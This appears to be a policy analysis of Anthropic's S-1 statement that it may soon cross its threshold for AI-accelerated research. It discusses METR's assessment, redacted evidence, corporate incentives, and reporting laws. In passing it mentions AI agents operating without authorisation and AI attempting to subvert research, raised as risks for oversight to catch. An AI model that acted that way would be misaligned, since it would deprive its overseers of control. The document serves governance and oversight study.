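Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. About a week later, Anthropic wrote in an amended version that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* that Anthropic told TechCrunch its current models had not reached the threshold but future ones might soon. A few days later, Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that the company had already crossed it.

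METR's estimate of a pace of roughly 2 can't settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because the estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low. The definition, at least in Cotra's paraphrase, also leaves several choices open, and they matter more than usual when the estimate is this close to the threshold.

The baseline is one of them. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the *fastest sustained* rate before AI contributed much. On Anthropic's index, the average was about 15 points a year before the break and 29 after it. If the company had once kept up 18 points a year for long enough to count as "sustained", the speed-up would be only 1.6 times. If AI was already contributing a good deal by 2025, the relevant period would end earlier, and the speed-up could be higher or lower.

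It is also unclear what counts as overall capabilities. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how well it applies to broader abilities. Someone who thinks models have improved more slowly at open-ended work could accept the index's figure of 1.9 and still deny that overall capabilities are improving twice as fast.

The condition about the cause is easier to meet, since AI only has to be a *plausible* explanation. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which more than meets this condition. But if AI had to produce the entire doubling by itself, it would miss the threshold, because 80% of a doubling is a speed-up of only about 1.7 times.

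The wording "observe or expect" favours Cotra, because a company that expects to be going twice as fast has arguably met the condition before any measurement confirms the speedup. Anthropic wrote "may imminently", which is slightly weaker than stating such an expectation.

Anthropic could remove most of this ambiguity by naming the index, the baseline period, how long a rate must last to count as sustained, and how likely a doubling has to be. For example, it could treat the threshold as met once it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the past year's rate is twice the highest rate of any year up to the end of 2024. People might still disagree about the probability, but they would all be estimating it for the same event.

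Whichever reading is right, a company can cross the threshold without its models being catastrophically dangerous, as METR thought Anthropic's July models plausibly had.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

AI companies have reasons to make automation sound advanced, most obviously to attract investors. According to Mowshowitz, the business plan in Anthropic's filing centers on closing the loop, so that AI builds better AI, and the filing warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Evidence that the loop is starting to close therefore makes the shares more attractive. It may also attract researchers who want to work where the field is moving fastest. Anthropic has another reason, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports his argument.

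But a company that reports a dramatic speed-up invites regulation and may have to pay for safeguards. Its rivals might also learn which methods are working. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of advanced AI and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, because the company wants to look as normal as possible to investors. So investors can give a company reasons both to exaggerate how fast its research is going and to minimise what could go wrong.

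Companies selling shares can face lawsuits for hiding a serious risk or for exaggerating their prospects. This discourages outright falsehoods, but it also encourages companies to use words like "may", which keep a statement true whether or not the event happens.

A company's incentive to understate its speed-up is probably strongest just below a threshold, because going from 1.97 to 2.03 could bring new obligations, while going from 1.4 to 1.5 changes little. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) could report only Anthropic's public statement in August that the speed-up was below 2, not the doubts in the private version, which Brinsa describes. Those doubts don't prove that Anthropic understated the number, but when an estimate is that close to a threshold, outsiders should give little weight to which side the company reports.

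Small errors can also happen to favour the company. In its review of the February risk report, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, which affected one of 16 responses, or about 6% of the sample. It could easily have been an honest mistake, and it came to light because METR had seen more of the evidence than the public had.

### What published figures leave out

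Publishing figures lets anyone criticise them. In June, Anthropic released previously unreported internal data, and Kwa used the code counts to estimate a labour uplift well below what staff reported. But readers can check only the reasoning based on such data. They can't count the code themselves or find out which figures the company decided not to publish.

A report can also withhold evidence without visible redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on tests, monitoring and a staff survey that were not public. METR did not examine whether Anthropic had good reason to leave this material out.

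Outsiders can sometimes find their own evidence. METR would probably have rejected the February report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted that the risk was very low because, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key areas, and nobody reported that it had. This kind of check requires a released model, so outsiders depend on what companies show them about the unreleased models used to build the next generation.

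### What a reader of METR's assessment can check

Evaluators with inside access can see much more, but their readers may not see that evidence. METR could always disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also described, at least in general terms, every redaction that was important to its conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

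| Question | What an outside reader has to go on |
|---|---|
| Have Anthropic's scores risen faster since October 2025? | METR's graph of the index, and public benchmark results for the released models |
| Did training compute grow faster than before? | METR's statement that it did not, based on internal figures |
| Is AI the main cause? | METR's judgement and some interview quotations, without the most informative evidence |
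| Will a bottleneck slow progress in the next year? | METR's judgement, without the details |
| How does Anthropic divide compute between safety and capabilities? | No finding from METR |

A reader can therefore check whether the index's slope changes in late 2025, as dprkay and nostalgebraist did on LessWrong, but mostly has to trust METR's explanation of why. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. METR itself had to rely on Anthropic's records, although it could question the staff who produced them.

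The last row of the table is there because Anthropic withdrew part of METR's assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. In that part, METR was going to examine how the company split its compute between safety and capabilities. METR's assessment therefore can't confirm the figures Anthropic had published for a week in July, which were about 6% for safety work and 12% for AI-driven research. The withdrawal is not evidence that the split was embarrassing.

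The redactions may have been unusually heavy because of the subject. By comparison, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of AI agents operating without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. Information about how fast a company's methods are improving, and why, is closer to the trade secrets that rivals most want. Protecting such secrets is reasonable, but here it hid most of the evidence that would show whether AI caused the acceleration.

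Evaluators have incentives too. METR was unpaid, but it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, and it warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Giving the same records to a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the company, would show how much the conclusions depend on one team's judgement, even if the records stayed private.

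Timing is another weakness. METR's review of the risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July came out on 5 November, 113 days later. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old pace, that delay covered more than seven months of progress at the old rate. Brinsa argues that when models help to build their successors, oversight either happens during the delay before disclosure or doesn't happen at all. An accurate annual audit could still describe models that the company no longer uses for its research.

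### Confidential reports and industry totals

Confidential reporting to governments would avoid much of the conflict between openness and trade secrets. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for this, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals or averages. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert the research, the distribution of compute, and compute as a share of R&D spending.

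Publishing an average keeps each company's figure confidential only if the average covers enough companies. Suppose two companies report that AI-driven research takes 20% and 40% of their research compute, and the government publishes the average of 30%. Each company can work out the other's figure from its own. This is much harder with five similar companies, but the average can then hide the most important case, in which one company is far above the others. If four companies report 10% and the fifth reports 60%, the average is 20%, and nobody outside the government would know that one company was far ahead.

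Toner and colleagues worry about this case, in which research speeds up enormously inside a company and outsiders notice only when the resulting systems start to have large effects. A government could publish the highest figure as well as the average, without naming the company. It would also need each company's figures and a way to check them, since a company can be as selective in a confidential report as in a public one.

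The four metrics on the government list would not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. They measure how much AI does, what it costs and whether people remain in control, not how fast capabilities are improving. To check the threshold, a government would also need scores for unreleased models and the amount of compute used to train them.

Chan and colleagues want companies to measure how much of their research is automated. They consider the number of researchers, the distribution of compute and compute's share of spending fairly easy to track, while records of how researchers spend their time take more work. They also want companies to find out whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research. The easiest ways to start are staff surveys and tests of AI on research tasks, but randomised comparisons of people and AI take significantly more effort.

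Companies could begin to check whether people can still oversee the research by recording AI's part in important decisions, how researchers use their time, and what AI may do without approval. Rechecking AI-generated work for defects that reviewers missed would take the most effort, but it might also be the most informative, because a company can only learn how good its reviews are by finding the mistakes they missed.

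Nonprofits and other third parties can do some of this without anyone's permission. Chan and colleagues suggest that these groups estimate headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI's compute, and design surveys and time-tracking software for companies to use. Common tools would also make survey results easier to compare than Anthropic's have been.

### What the law requires

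Toner and colleagues observed in January 2026 that the first laws on transparency in frontier AI did not focus on indicators of AI R&D automation. This is still true of the main laws. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require safety frameworks, and will require incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires companies to report their acceleration, their staff's labour uplift, the share of experiments that AI designs or any comparison of AI and human teams.

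The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring one of the measurements. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training compute and give it to regulators on request. With benchmark scores for the same models, a regulator could begin to estimate compute efficiency gains, but couldn't tell whether people or AI had found the improvements.

SB 53 has two provisions that could matter more for automation than incident reporting. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, which is where AI R&D automation takes place. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is complying with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

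The second provision gives some legal force to companies' own thresholds. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. But a company still chooses its own threshold, and can usually change it by publishing a new version with its reasons. Under a definition as open as Anthropic's, a company with an estimated speed-up of 1.97 could probably say in good faith that it had or had not crossed the threshold.
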